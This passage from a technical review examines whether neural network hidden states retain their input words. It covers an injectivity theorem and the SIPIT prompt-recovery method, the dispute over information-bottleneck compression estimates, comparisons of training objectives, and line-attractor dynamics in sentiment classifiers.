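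The same paper turns the theorem into a recovery algorithm called SIPIT, which requires the model itself and the hidden states at every position of one layer. The state at the first position depends only on the first token, so SIPIT runs the model on candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed state. It then repeats this search at each later position, where the earlier tokens are already known. For T tokens and a vocabulary of size |V|, it takes at most T|V| trials, and it uses gradients to choose which candidates to try first. On GPT-2 Small, it recovered 100 prompts of 20 tokens without an error, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order took about 65 minutes.

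The last state alone also determines the prompt, but Nikolaou and colleagues leave efficient recovery from that state to future work. SIPIT tolerates errors in the observed states as long as they are smaller than half the *margin*, the smallest distance between the states that two different next tokens would produce after the same beginning. Injectivity guarantees only that the margin is above zero.

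A decoder that searches less thoroughly recovers less of the input. Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, tried to recover 10-token prompts from the last-layer states of GPT-2 Small. At each position, their method adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's state matches the observed one. It then looks for a real token by testing the vocabulary items nearest to that embedding.

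| Text | Maximum optimisation steps | Maximum candidates tested | Prompts recovered exactly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 600 | 100 | 10% |
| Web pages | 600 | 100 | 35% |
| Web pages | 1,000 | 2,000 | 66.9% |
| Web pages | 2,000 | 10,000 | 97.5% |

Słowikowski and Majewski credit the last gain to the wider choice of candidates, but the number of steps also doubled. In a separate test with 2,000 candidates, 2,000 steps were enough to recover about 84%. On 100 of the web prompts, SIPIT recovered everything at 0.65 seconds per token, while their most thorough setting recovered 96% at 30.6 seconds per token.

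The method failed mostly on the most common tokens, such as "the", "and", "of" and the comma. Their embeddings are close together, so even a tiny error in the artificial embedding can lead to the wrong token. The embeddings of names, digits and technical terms are further apart, and the method almost always got these right. If the theorem holds for GPT-2, the states determined the text in every run, so the errors came from the decoder.

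A text can be very hard to find even when a model's outputs uniquely determine it. Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, extend the injectivity result from hidden states to a model's output probabilities. They gave a model a hidden instruction to love a particular animal and had it write sequences of numbers. The probabilities behind those numbers in theory single out the instruction from all others, but seven of the eight existing search methods they tried never produced a prompt naming the animal in 20 attempts. Their own method named it in 18 of 20, though the prompts it found were close to the instruction in meaning and did not reproduce its wording.

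### Where the theorem stops

The theorem fails if two vocabulary items have exactly the same embedding, because no later layer can tell them apart. Random starting values rule this out, but many word-level classifiers are designed to give all rare words one shared "unknown" embedding, which removes the differences between those words before the network processes them.

The proof also doesn't cover functions that aren't real-analytic, such as rounding to a fixed set of values or the ReLU activation, which turns every negative number into zero and can therefore merge different inputs. This gap matters little for current language models, because Nikolaou and colleagues found real-analytic activations in all 18 models they surveyed. Słowikowski and Majewski add that fine-tuning preserves injectivity under the same conditions, but that models in which each position also sees later words remain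 an open question.

The theorem doesn't cover LSTM classifiers either. Much of the argument should carry over, since an LSTM consists of sigmoids, tanh functions, sums and products, all of which are real-analytic. The proof would need one setting of the weights that separates any two given texts, and one is easy to find for a left-to-right LSTM. Hold every gate at one half, and let the new material depend only on the current word, as a number a(word). After the last word, the cell state is

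½a(last word) + ¼a(word before it) + ⅛a(word before that) + …

"Slow but" gives ½a(but) + ¼a(slow), while "but slow" gives ½a(slow) + ¼a(but). The two differ unless a(slow) = a(but), and for any two different texts, some choice of values makes their sums differ. This is only a sketch, and a full proof would also have to cover attention and the optimiser. The theorem for transformers covers plain gradient descent, not the adaptive optimisers that most people use.

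The toy LSTM also shows a limit of all such proofs, which assume numbers of unlimited precision. A standard 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits. A word 30 steps back contributes 2⁻³¹ of its value to the sum, so rounding will almost always erase it, even though it is recoverable in exact arithmetic.

Text length also limits recovery. The single vector s in Tutek and Šnajder's classifier has too few bits to give every possible hospital discharge note its own value, so some notes must share one, whatever the weights are. Neither limit matters much for recovering a word from the hidden state at its own position, because the word's contribution is undiminished there and the state has more than enough bits to represent it.

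### Four reviews, squeezed together

Injectivity has an awkward consequence for anyone who wants to measure compression. If the input X is discrete and the network is deterministic and injective, then knowing the state Z leaves no uncertainty about X. So H(X|Z) = 0, and

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z) = H(X)

*Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) points out that in feedforward networks with strictly increasing activations such as tanh, the mutual information between a discrete input and each layer equals the entropy of the input throughout training. For continuous inputs, the mutual information is infinite. A published curve in which it falls must therefore show some other quantity.

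Researchers usually compute such curves by *binning*. They divide each neuron's range into intervals and record only which interval a value falls in. Suppose that the hidden state in the earlier example, with its four equally common reviews, is a single number.

| Review | State early in training | State late in training |
|---|---|---|
| "superb film" | 0.75 | 0.82 |
| "superb movie" | 0.25 | 0.72 |
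| "dull film" | −0.25 | −0.72 |
| "dull movie" | −0.75 | −0.82 |

With bins of width 0.5, every review starts in its own bin, and the estimate is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Late in training, the two "superb" reviews share the top bin and the two "dull" reviews share the bottom one, so the estimate drops to 1 bit. But the four numbers are still different, so the true mutual information is still 2 bits. Narrowing the bins to 0.05 brings the late estimate back to 2 bits.

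If the network itself adds noise, the fall in mutual information is real. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 added to the state, nobody can reliably tell 0.82 from 0.72. The state then carries only about 0.16 bits about the noun, and the total falls from almost 2 bits to about 1.16. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the same gap is ten standard deviations wide, and almost no information is lost. The size of the fall depends on the noise level, much as a binned estimate depends on the width of the bins.

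Binning can also miss squeezing altogether. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits and gave each neuron only two bins. For 10,000 images, the mutual information estimate stayed at about ln 10,000 ≈ 9.21 nats in every layer throughout training, because nearly every image had its own combination of bins. Yet the states for images of the same digit moved closer together in the later layers. With two bins per number, a hidden state of 300 numbers has 2^300 possible combinations, so a flat curve would not show that the states had stayed spread out.

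Other estimators, such as the one Voita and colleagues used, group the states into a fixed number of clusters and record only each state's cluster. With k clusters, the estimate cannot exceed log₂ k bits, and it too depends on a resolution the researcher picks.

### The dispute over compression

The best-known of these curves come from Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby. They trained a network with seven tanh layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 neurons to assign one of two labels to patterns of 12 binary digits. They sorted each neuron's output into 30 bins and plotted every layer's estimated information about the input against its information about the label, on what is known as the information plane. Information about the label rose during the first few hundred passes through the training data. Then, over thousands of further passes, the estimated information about the input fell.

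They concluded that most of training goes into compressing the input and attributed the compression to gradient noise. Once the error is small, random fluctuations dominate the weight updates and the weights wander. They argued that this wandering removes irrelevant detail.

There are 4,096 equally likely patterns, so the true mutual information in an injective network is 12 bits throughout. When Goldfeld and colleagues recomputed the curves with ever finer bins, the curves flattened out towards that value. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had warned that mutual information does not reflect the structure of a deterministic function, and had proposed adding a little noise to fix this. But they measured the hidden layers by binning, which was part of the measurement rather than the network.

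Saxe and colleagues (2018) raised a different objection, that the shape of the curves came from the tanh function. According to *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022), the critics didn't see the same shape with ReLU, and Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby disputed the critics' method of estimating mutual information. With tanh, larger weights can push different outputs into the same bin. Suppose three inputs give a neuron the values 0.5, 0.75 and 1 before the tanh. The outputs are 0.46, 0.64 and 0.76, which fall into three different bins out of 30. If training makes the weights four times larger, the values become 2, 3 and 4 and the outputs become 0.964, 0.995 and 0.9993, which are all in the top bin. ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged, so the larger weights would have moved its three outputs further apart.

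To determine what the curves showed, Goldfeld and colleagues added noise to the network, which gives the mutual information a definite value that can change. Small amounts of noise hardly affect performance. Their digit classifier averaged about 50 errors both without noise and with noise of standard deviation 0.05. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) therefore treats noisy networks as a reasonable stand-in for deterministic ones.

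In the noisy version of the tanh network, information about the input rose, then fell as states of the same class bunched together. Constraining the weights so that they didn't saturate the neurons, or push them to their extremes, removed almost all of this compression, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the constraint. There was hardly any compression with ReLU either. These results support Saxe and colleagues' account of the original experiment. But a purely linear network also compressed, as did a two-neuron example with a version of ReLU that never saturates, so saturation isn't the only possible cause.

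Their simplest case was a single tanh neuron with four inputs, three of them sharing a label. With little noise, training first separated all four inputs and then merged the three, so the information rose and then fell. With more noise, the three were never distinguishable, and the information only rose. Whether the neuron "compresses" thus depends on the noise level, which limits how finely its outputs can be distinguished.

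Goldfeld and colleagues conclude that the earlier studies had been tracking clustering all along. That reading also fits neural collapse.

Nikolaou and colleagues present their theorem as a challenge to accounts of learning as compression. The theorem rules out literal compression, in which different inputs get the same state, but a network can still squeeze states close together while keeping them distinct, as the four reviews show. Their measurements in GPT-2 Small suggest that it doesn't do this. The smallest distance between the states for 1,000 different next tokens, averaged over 100 prompts, rose from 1.85 in the first layer to 4.64 in the last. But GPT-2 Small learned to predict words, and training only on labels puts more pressure on a network to pull its inputs together.

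### What a given decoder can use

True mutual information can't reflect the squeezing, and binned estimates reflect it at an arbitrary resolution, so a better measure has to specify the decoder. Xu and colleagues define usable information relative to a chosen family of decoders. The results below are for the four reviews, with logistic regression as the family.

| Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
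|---|---|---|
| Mutual information with the noun | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| The same, estimated with bins of width 0.5 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Usable information about the noun | 0.15 bits | 0.003 bits |
| Usable information about the adjective | 1 bit | 1 bit |

Logistic regression on a single number can use only a tendency for one noun to have higher values than the other. Early in training, the "film" reviews average 0.25 and the "movie" reviews −0.25. Late in training, the averages are 0.05 and −0.05, so the tendency has almost disappeared. A decoder with three cut-off points, at −0.77, 0 and 0.77, would still identify the noun every time.

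The right family of decoders depends on the purpose. For privacy, it should include decoders that can run the model on thousands of candidates, and SIPIT shows how much these can extract. For explaining a classifier's decision, simple decoders matter more, because the classifier's own output layer is linear and a person looking at an attention map doesn't decode anything. A word that can be recovered only by searching the vocabulary is of little help to that person, even if, as Nikolaou and colleagues argue, missing information isn't the reason probes fail.

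Tutek and Šnajder's claim that label-only training makes a network discard its input is therefore too strong if "discard" means that nothing could recover the words. They could still make the weaker claim that label-only training makes a word harder for a simple decoder to read from the word's own hidden state than other training objectives do.

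## Measured retention under different training objectives

A direct test of whether label-only training makes words harder to read would require training the same network on the same texts several times, changing only the objective and including label prediction among the objectives. Voita and colleagues came close, but they compared translation, next-word prediction and masked language modelling, and left out classification. In *What you can cram into a single $&!#\* vector*, Conneau, Kruszewski and colleagues (2018) trained some networks on a classification task, but they tested one vector for the whole sentence rather than the hidden state at each word. These measurements show how much the objective matters, but they only suggest how readable each word would be in a classifier's hidden states.

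### One transformer, three objectives

Voita and colleagues trained three versions of a transformer with six layers and 512 numbers in each hidden state. All three had the same starting weights and the same training text, 5.8 million English sentences with German translations, but the two language models used only the English side. For the translation model, they examined the encoder, which reads the English sentence. They found the same patterns with English–French data, with training sets of 2.5 million to 38 million sentence pairs, and with other random starting weights.

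They also compared whole layers across models with canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear transformations that best match two sets of vectors. Models with different objectives differed much more than models with the same objective and different starting weights, so the starting weights alone don't explain the differences. But training length and available context also varied between the models. The masked model trained for a million steps, and the others trained until they converged. The next-word model had access only to earlier words, while the other two had the whole sentence.

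Voita and colleagues estimated how much information a hidden state contained about the token at its own position, using 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most frequent tokens. They sorted each layer's states into 10,000 clusters and calculated the mutual information between a token and its cluster, which can't exceed log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits. Because there are ten times as many clusters as distinct tokens, one token's states can spread over several clusters without lowering the estimate. The estimate falls only when states of different tokens share a cluster. Like any clustering estimate, it depends on the number of clusters.

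With next-word prediction, the estimate fell steeply from the bottom layer to the top. With translation, it fell much less. With masked language modelling, it fell and then recovered in the top two layers.

This is roughly what we would expect from the three losses. In the next-word model, information about the following word rose through the layers as information about the current word fell.

The next-word model's information about the current word may have fallen steeply because training did not reward keeping it, or because information about the next word displaced it. Training doesn't reward a classifier for keeping the current word either, but the classifier has much less information to put in its place. A binary label takes at most 1 bit, while choosing among the roughly 32,000 tokens in Voita and colleagues' vocabulary can take up to 15. If displacement caused the fall, a classifier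 might keep more information about its input words than a next-word model does.

### The same curves without mutual information

Mutual information is hard to estimate from a limited sample of vectors with 512 dimensions, so Voita and colleagues ran a second test that doesn't need it. They picked 100 words at random from the 5,000 most frequent and collected the hidden states of 1,000 occurrences of each. To each set they added the states of 9,000 occurrences of the ten words with the most similar embeddings, which for "is" would be words such as "are", "was" and "were". For each state of the chosen word, they found its nearest neighbors among these 10,000 states and measured the share that belonged to the same word. That share would be about 10% if the states were thoroughly mixed and close to 100% if each word's states stayed together.

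The resulting curves looked very similar to the mutual information curves for all three objectives, so the pattern is unlikely to have come from the clustering.

The test also comes closer to measuring whether a hidden state can stand for its word, because it needs no trained decoder. However, it compares states with other states in the same layer rather than with embeddings, so rotating the whole layer wouldn't change the score.

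In the translation and next-word models, the states of frequent tokens also changed more between layers than those of rare tokens, although in the next-word model this difference shrank towards the top layers. The states of prepositions and conjunctions changed a lot and had little influence on other positions, while rare tokens generally had more influence. The mutual information curves cover only the 1,000 most frequent tokens, so they may overstate the loss for a rarer word such as "superb", which matters more to a sentiment classifier. This is uncertain because a state can change a lot and still identify its word.

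### Why masked language modelling brings the word back

The recovery in the top two layers is better understood as a prediction that matches the input than as a memory of it. For the main curves, Voita and colleagues gave the masked model intact sentences, where the correct prediction at each position is the word already there. They separately examined positions where a random word had replaced the original, as if "a slow but superb film" had become "a slow but superb carrot". At these positions, information about the visible word ("carrot") decreased from layer to layer, while information about the original word ("film") increased.

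Wettig, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Should You Mask 15% in Masked Language Modeling?*, tested the cause of the recovery by changing the training procedure. The usual procedure, introduced with BERT, selects 15% of the tokens for prediction, then blanks out 80% of these, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves 10% unchanged. An unchanged token is easy to predict because the answer is in the input, and Wettig and colleagues note that it adds very little to the loss. But these are the positions where the loss rewards a state for carrying its own visible token to the output layer.

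They trained four versions of a 24-layer model with a higher masking rate (40%), then estimated how much information about the input token remained at each layer, as Voita and colleagues had done.

| Tokens the model had to predict | Information about the input token, from bottom to top |
|---|---|
| 40% blanked | Falls and doesn't recover |
| 40% blanked, plus 5% unchanged | Falls, then recovers in the last few layers |
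| 35% blanked, 5% random | Falls faster and doesn't recover |
| 40% in the usual mixture of blanked, random and unchanged | Falls, then recovers in the last few layers |

The word becomes readable again at its own position only if training includes tokens that are selected for prediction but left unchanged. At the usual 15% selection rate, these make up just 1.5% of the text. This is the best causal evidence that training the model to predict a position's own word makes the word easier to read there, because the training versions differed only in what the model saw and predicted at the selected tokens. The main weakness is that Wettig and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the pre-training with several random seeds.

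The version trained only on blanks is also the closest analogy to a classifier. It never has to predict a visible word, so that word's hidden states affect the loss only through their influence on other positions. Similarly, a word's hidden state in a classifier affects the loss only through the weighted average and the states at neighbouring words. In the masked model, the hidden states of visible words lost information about those words and gained information about their context, even though there was no prediction target at those positions to cause the loss. This suggests that a lack of reward for keeping information may be enough to make a network discard it. However, the same weights also process the blanked positions, so the processing learned for them may carry over to the visible words.

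Restoring the word hardly affected how well the models later learned to classify. After fine-tuning on sentiment labels from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, accuracy was 92.8% for the version trained only on blanks, 93.0% for the usual mixture and 93.3% for the version with extra unchanged tokens. On the task of judging whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, the accuracies were 91.6%, 91.2% and 91.0%, in the same order. These results don't show what fine-tuning on labels did to the words that were still readable, because the information curves cover only pre-training.

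### Untrained LSTMs as a control

Most of the classifiers in the dispute over attention are LSTMs, and a transformer may treat its words differently. *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does* (Zhang and Bowman, 2018) compared LSTMs trained on translation, language modelling, autoencoding and skip-thought (predicting an adjacent sentence from the current one). It also included untrained LSTMs with random weights. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units had to identify the word at a nearby position from a single hidden state, choosing from about 1,000 words. The probe did better with the untrained networks than with any of the trained ones.

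Voita and colleagues explain this by saying that an untrained network is not forced to discard its input. That is plausible, but Zhang and Bowman's probe measured how well neighbouring words could be decoded from a state, not how well the state kept its own word. Given the state at "film", for example, the probe might have had to predict "superb", one position earlier. Random weights mix neighbouring words into each state in a form that the probe can decode, and training on any of the four objectives made those words harder to decode.

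A probe can score well on an untrained network, so a good score doesn't prove that a network has learned anything. When trained on all the available data, a part-of-speech probe reached 93.7% accuracy on the first layer of an untrained LSTM, compared with 96.2% on a bidirectional language model trained on 5 million sentences. Zhang and Bowman suspected that the probe was memorising combinations of neighbouring words and their tags. When the probe was trained on only 1% of the tagging data, its accuracy fell to 74.5% on the untrained network but only to 94.0% on the language model.

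A poor probe score does not prove that a network has discarded the words, either. The autoencoders also did worse than the untrained networks at identifying neighbours, yet they reproduced their input almost perfectly. Their perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model chooses between, was between 1.0 and 1.2. The encoder as a whole must therefore have preserved the sentences, even though the probe had trouble identifying neighbouring words from individual states.

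### An indirect test of each state's own word

The part-of-speech scores also indicate indirectly whether a hidden state retains the word at its position. Always guessing a word's most common tag gives 89.9% accuracy. A probe that scores well below this can't be recovering the word from the hidden state reliably enough to predict its usual tag. A score above 89.9% is harder to interpret, because the context also helps to predict the tag. The results below are for networks trained on 5 million sentences, the largest amount that Zhang and Bowman used for every objective. "With attention" means that the decoder can use the encoder's states at every position.

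| Training objective | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| None (random weights) | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| Language modelling in both directions | 96.2% | 96.6% |
| Translation, with attention | 95.9% | 96.0% |
| Translation, without attention | 95.8% | 92.9% |
| Skip-thought, with attention | 92.2% | 76.4% |
| Skip-thought, without attention | 94.3% | 86.1% |
| Autoencoding, with attention | 91.8% | 88.1% |
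| Autoencoding, without attention | 92.1% | 70.7% |

The lowest score comes from the autoencoder, even though its objective requires the network to keep every word. A likely explanation is that, without attention, the decoder works from a summary of the sentence and never uses the states at individual positions. The second-layer state at "film" therefore doesn't have to keep "film" in a readable form, as long as the summary contains it. Zhang and Bowman conclude that autoencoders don't capture rich syntactic features, but this alone can't explain a score 19 points below what the word by itself would give.

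Zhang and Bowman's results are relevant to judging a classifier's scores, although they didn't train a classifier. A low score means little without scores for the same network before training and after training on other objectives. If skip-thought and autoencoding can also make words hard to read from a network's representations, a classifier that does so isn't necessarily unusual.

### Expansion and compression during training

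The networks in the experiments so far had finished training. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) followed much larger language models during training. Their main example was OLMo2 7B, a next-token predictor with 7 billion parameters whose developers released copies from many stages of training. Conklin and colleagues ran these copies on 10,000 texts from a broad web crawl and averaged their estimates over all layers.

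The mutual information estimates use soft entropy because clustering would take too much computation at this scale. Soft entropy scales every hidden state to length 1 and calculates its cosine similarity to each of 100 random directions. A softmax turns the similarities into 100 shares that add up to 1, with larger shares for the directions closest to the state. Averaging these shares over all states gives a probability distribution whose entropy measures how evenly the states cover the directions. The same calculation for the states of a single token gives a lower entropy if those states are concentrated around certain directions. The mutual information estimate is the overall entropy minus the average entropy for individual tokens, divided by its maximum so that it lies between 0 and 1.

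The estimate can fall close to zero even when the states still identify the word, as an example with two directions shows. Suppose that "film" and "movie" are equally common, that the states of "film" have average shares of 0.9 and 0.1, and that those of "movie" have 0.1 and 0.9. The overall shares are equal, so the overall entropy is 1 bit. The entropy for each word is 0.47 bits, so the estimate is 0.53 bits. If training changes the shares to 0.6 and 0.4 for "film" and the reverse for "movie", the estimate falls to 0.03 bits. A decoder could still separate the words perfectly if the states of each word varied little.

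The input is also hard to define for a language model, because each hidden state depends on all the text so far. Most long passages occur only once in a sample, so there is no group of states to average. Conklin and colleagues instead group the states by the last one, two, three or four tokens. When they group by one token, they measure how much information a state contains about its own token, as Voita and colleagues did.

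Early in the training of OLMo2 7B, its states became more informative about both the current token and the tokens that followed. Later, as the loss began to level off, information about the current token fell while information about the following tokens stayed about the same. With longer contexts, both fell in this later phase. The information bottleneck theory of deep learning predicts this pattern of expansion followed by compression.

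The 32-billion-parameter OLMo2 model behaved much like the 7-billion one, but the 1-billion model went through the expansion phase and then fluctuated without compressing much. Size alone doesn't explain whether a model compresses. In the Pythia family, whose models trained on far less text, the 1.4-billion-parameter model went through both phases, while the 6.9-billion one was still expanding late in training. Conklin and colleagues suggest that compression depends on a model's size relative to the complexity of its data.

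Conklin and colleagues argue that language models retain only the information relevant to their objective, but their estimates can't support a claim that strong. If the injectivity theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues applies, the true mutual information cannot fall. The fall in the estimates means that different tokens have become harder to tell apart by their directions, at the resolution of the estimator. Conklin and colleagues say that their estimates are useful for comparing models but may not match the true entropy.

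Across 47 open models, those whose hidden states held less information about the current token tended to do better on six benchmarks (a rank correlation of −0.38). In the better models, a smaller share of the information in the hidden states was about the current token and a larger share was about the few tokens before it. If the relationship is general, the hidden states of stronger language models are less specific to their own words, which matters to anyone who wants to read a hidden state as its word. But this is only a correlation, and the models differ in many other ways.

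The early expansion in Conklin and colleagues' models, which weren't classifiers, shows that an objective can make the current word easier to read at first, even if it later makes it harder. Baena and colleagues found a similar sequence in their photo classifier, where exact ages became easier to recover and then harder. How easily words can be read from a classifier may therefore depend on the length of training as well as the objective.

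### Spread is not the same as retention

Some research on compression measures how varied the hidden states are, rather than whether the words can be identified from them. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) put the hidden states of a text into the rows of a matrix Z and calculate the eigenvalues of ZZᵀ, which show how the states are distributed over independent directions. Dividing each eigenvalue by their total gives proportions p₁, p₂ and so on, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ. If a text has four states of equal length at right angles to each other, each proportion is ¼ and the entropy is 2 bits. If all four lie along one line through the origin, only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the entropy is zero.

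Four states at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 along the same line are all different, so a decoder could identify each word from its state's distance even though the entropy is low. Entropy can also be high when the states don't represent their own words, because swapping the states among the words doesn't change it.

Skean and colleagues found that models trained to predict the next token markedly compress their representations in the middle layers, a pattern they call a compression valley. Masked and bidirectional models showed milder changes. Image models that predict their input step by step showed the same valley, so Skean and colleagues concluded that the training objective matters more than whether the data are words or pictures.

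These shapes are almost the opposite of those that Voita and colleagues found. In their experiment, information about the current word dipped and recovered in the masked model but kept falling in the next-word model. The results don't conflict, because Skean and colleagues measure how varied the states are, while Voita and colleagues measure how well the states identify their words. Skean and colleagues' comparison is also less controlled, since two of the next-token models they plotted, Pythia-410M and Mamba-370M, differ from the masked model, BERT-base, in architecture and training data as well as objective.

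A less varied layer can still be very useful for predicting labels. Skean and colleagues tested existing models on 32 tasks, including classification, and found that the best layer was often near the middle of the network. On average, it beat the final layer by 2% to 16%. Because they tested existing models, their results don't show how a network changes when its only objective is to predict labels.

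### Sentence encoders trained on labels

Of these comparisons, only the one by Conneau and colleagues used a label as an encoder's main training objective. They trained some encoders on natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They trained others to translate into French, German or Finnish, to reproduce the input, to write out its grammatical structure, or to predict the next sentence, and they left some untrained. The encoders were two-layer bidirectional LSTMs and convolutional networks, which combine nearby words through a stack of filters. All used the same fixed word embeddings, so any difference in what they kept came from the later layers.

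Each encoder turned a sentence into a single vector. To test how well the vector preserved words, Conneau and colleagues chose 1,000 words of medium frequency and collected sentences that each contained exactly one of them. They trained a probe on 100,000 sentences to identify the word from the vector, and tested it on 10,000 more. A simple classifier that saw the words themselves was 97.8% accurate, so the task is easy when the words are readable.

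According to Zhang and Bowman, the untrained encoders did better than many of the trained ones on this test. Conneau and colleagues also found that a plain average of the word embeddings, with no encoder, preserved words well. This fits the results for LSTMs trained without labels. A low word-content score for an encoder trained on labels could therefore be blamed on the labels only if encoders trained on other objectives scored higher.

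Natural language inference also favours keeping words more than most classification tasks do. The encoder processes each sentence separately, without information about which words will matter when the two are compared. If one sentence is "a man is watching a film" and the other is "a man is watching a play", the classifier can detect the difference only if the encoder has kept "film". A sentiment classifier can ignore the noun, so it could keep far fewer words than an inference model, although the labels carry little information in both cases, at most 1 bit for two labels and 1.6 bits for three.

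The test also can't show where in the network a word becomes hard to read. The sentence vector is comparable to s, the weighted sum in Tutek and Šnajder's classifier. A word that a probe can't read from s may still be easy to read from the hidden state at that word's position.

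## What recurrent classifiers store instead of the words

A probe can show that a word is hard to read from a hidden state, but not what the state contains instead. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) analyzed recurrent networks trained only on sentiment labels. They found that the hidden states mostly hold a running total of the positive and negative evidence so far.

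The experiments used four types of recurrent network: three with gates (the LSTM, the GRU and the update gate RNN) and one without (the "vanilla" RNN). Each network was trained on 500,000 Yelp reviews, 50,000 IMDB film reviews, or the 11,855 sentences of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank.

Plots of single units over the course of a review looked impossible to interpret. Principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most, revealed a simpler structure. For the LSTM trained on Yelp, two or three directions accounted for about 90% of the variance in the hidden states from 1,000 test reviews. In untrained networks, the states from the same reviews spread over many more directions, so training caused the narrowing.

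### States that stay where they are

A fixed point is a hidden state h\* that the network's update F leaves unchanged, so h\* = F(h\*, x) for a given input x. Maheswaranathan and colleagues set x to zero, which is a reasonable stand-in for an uninformative word because the average word embedding was very close to zero. They started from states that the network had visited while reading reviews, then numerically adjusted each state h to minimize the squared distance between h and F(h, 0). This gave about 500 approximate fixed points for each architecture.

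The points lay close to a single curve, which ran in the same direction as the output layer's weights. When the network started from a random state and received no input, its state almost stopped changing within a few steps. Researchers call such a curve a *line attractor*. States off the line move back towards it and states on the line stay roughly where they are, so the position along the line can store a number.

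To find out how long the network stores it, Maheswaranathan and colleagues replaced the update near each fixed point with a linear approximation:

Δhₜ ≈ J_rec Δhₜ₋₁ + J_inp xₜ

Here Δh is the displacement from the fixed point. The matrix J_rec determines how much of a displacement carries over to the next step, and J_inp determines how a word's embedding shifts the state. Along an eigenvector of J_rec, each step multiplies the displacement by the eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 0.7 leaves 3% of a displacement after ten words, while one of 0.999 leaves 84% after 175 words, about the average length of a Yelp review.

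In the Yelp LSTM, a displacement of the state in the slowest-decaying direction took about 1,000 words to shrink to 37% of its size, which corresponds to an eigenvalue of about 0.999. In the next two directions, this took about 100 words, so only 17% of a displacement would remain after an average review. Displacements in the other directions decayed faster. The slowest direction ran along the line attractor, so a word's lasting effect depended mainly on how far its embedding pushed the state along the line. Positive words pushed it one way, negative words the other, and neutral words hardly moved it.

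A bag-of-words classifier also adds up evidence word by word. It learns one weight for each word, sums the weights and ignores word order. Its test accuracy shows how well such a sum can classify text.

| Texts | Bag of words | LSTM | GRU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 93.4% | 95.1% | 95.8% |
| IMDB | 88.5% | 86.9% | 86.9% |
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank | 79.7% | 80.1% | 80.3% |

The recurrent networks' other capabilities improved their results by at most a few points, and on IMDB the networks did worse than the simple sum.

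Over a single step, the linear approximation's error was about 10% of the length of the state vector. The errors built up over a whole review, and the linearised LSTM classified much less accurately than the real one. A linear model trained from scratch came within about 3% of the LSTM, so the gap was probably caused by accumulated error rather than any need for a more complicated computation. The line attractor still describes the network's main behaviour, but it can't replace the network.

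### A running total, word by word

*How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (Maheswaranathan and Sussillo, 2020) uses a toy language in which each word has a valence between −2 and +2. "Awful" is −2, "good" is +1 and "the" is 0. If the other words in the review "the cast was good but the plot was awful" are also 0, the running total is 0 until "good" raises it to +1, and "awful" then lowers it to −1.

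| Word | Valence | Total after the word |
|---|---|---|
| the | 0 | 0 |
| cast | 0 | 0 |
| was | 0 | 0 |
| good | +1 | +1 |
| but | 0 | +1 |
| the | 0 | +1 |
| plot | 0 | +1 |
| was | 0 | +1 |
| awful | −2 | −1 |

The final total is negative, so the classifier gives the right label. But if the hidden state held only the running total, the two occurrences of "the" would have different states, because "good" comes between them. The second "the" would have the same state as "good", "but", "plot" and the second "was". That state would reflect the praise for the cast and contain nothing specific to "the", so any attention weight on that position would apply to the praise.

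Such a network is unusually easy to read as an accumulator. Anyone who knows the direction of the line can track the network's estimate of the sentiment through the review and see where it changes. However, the individual states are nearly useless as representations of the words at their positions.

The change between neighbouring states is a better guide to a word than either state alone. Subtracting the total before "awful" from the total after it gives −2, the word's valence. This doesn't identify the word, because "dreadful" might have the same valence, and the difference is zero for any neutral word.

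### From a line to a simplex

With more than two labels, the network needs more than one total. In *The geometry of integration in text classification RNNs*, Aitken, Ramasesh and colleagues (2020) found that a classifier with three topics used two dimensions, although they had expected three, one for each topic.

The softmax in the output layer depends only on the differences between scores, so the network does not need to store their overall level. For example, the scores 5, 3 and 1 give the same probabilities as 7, 5 and 3. N classes have N − 1 independent differences, and the corresponding shape is an (N−1)-dimensional simplex, which is a line segment for two classes, a triangle for three and a tetrahedron for four.

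Aitken and colleagues first tested this on artificial texts whose vocabulary was one evidence word for each class and one neutral word. The correct label was the class with the most evidence words. With three classes, two dimensions contained more than 97% of the variance in the states, which filled an equilateral triangle. Each evidence word moved the state towards its class's corner, while the neutral word barely moved it. With N classes, for N up to ten, N − 1 dimensions contained more than 95% of the variance. The output layer's weight vectors pointed to the corners and had the same symmetrical arrangement as the class averages in neural collapse.

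Real texts gave similar but less regular shapes. The networks learned to sort news reports or encyclopedia entries by subject, and their states formed a rough triangle for three subjects and a rough tetrahedron for four. Most words behaved like the artificial neutral word, but a few, such as "football", moved the state far towards one corner. A word had much the same effect wherever the state was in the triangle, so word order had little influence on the result.

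Other kinds of label produced other shapes:

| Labels | What the network tracks | Shape |
|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | One balance of evidence | Line |
| N topics, one per text | N − 1 relative scores | Simplex |
| Three or five star ratings | Roughly, sentiment and intensity | Plane |
| N emotions, each present or absent | N separate balances | Hypercube (a square for two) |

In the star-rating networks, "okay" counted as evidence for three stars, and "horrible" had a different effect from several uses of "poor". Two dimensions accounted for more than 98% of the variance for five-star Yelp reviews.

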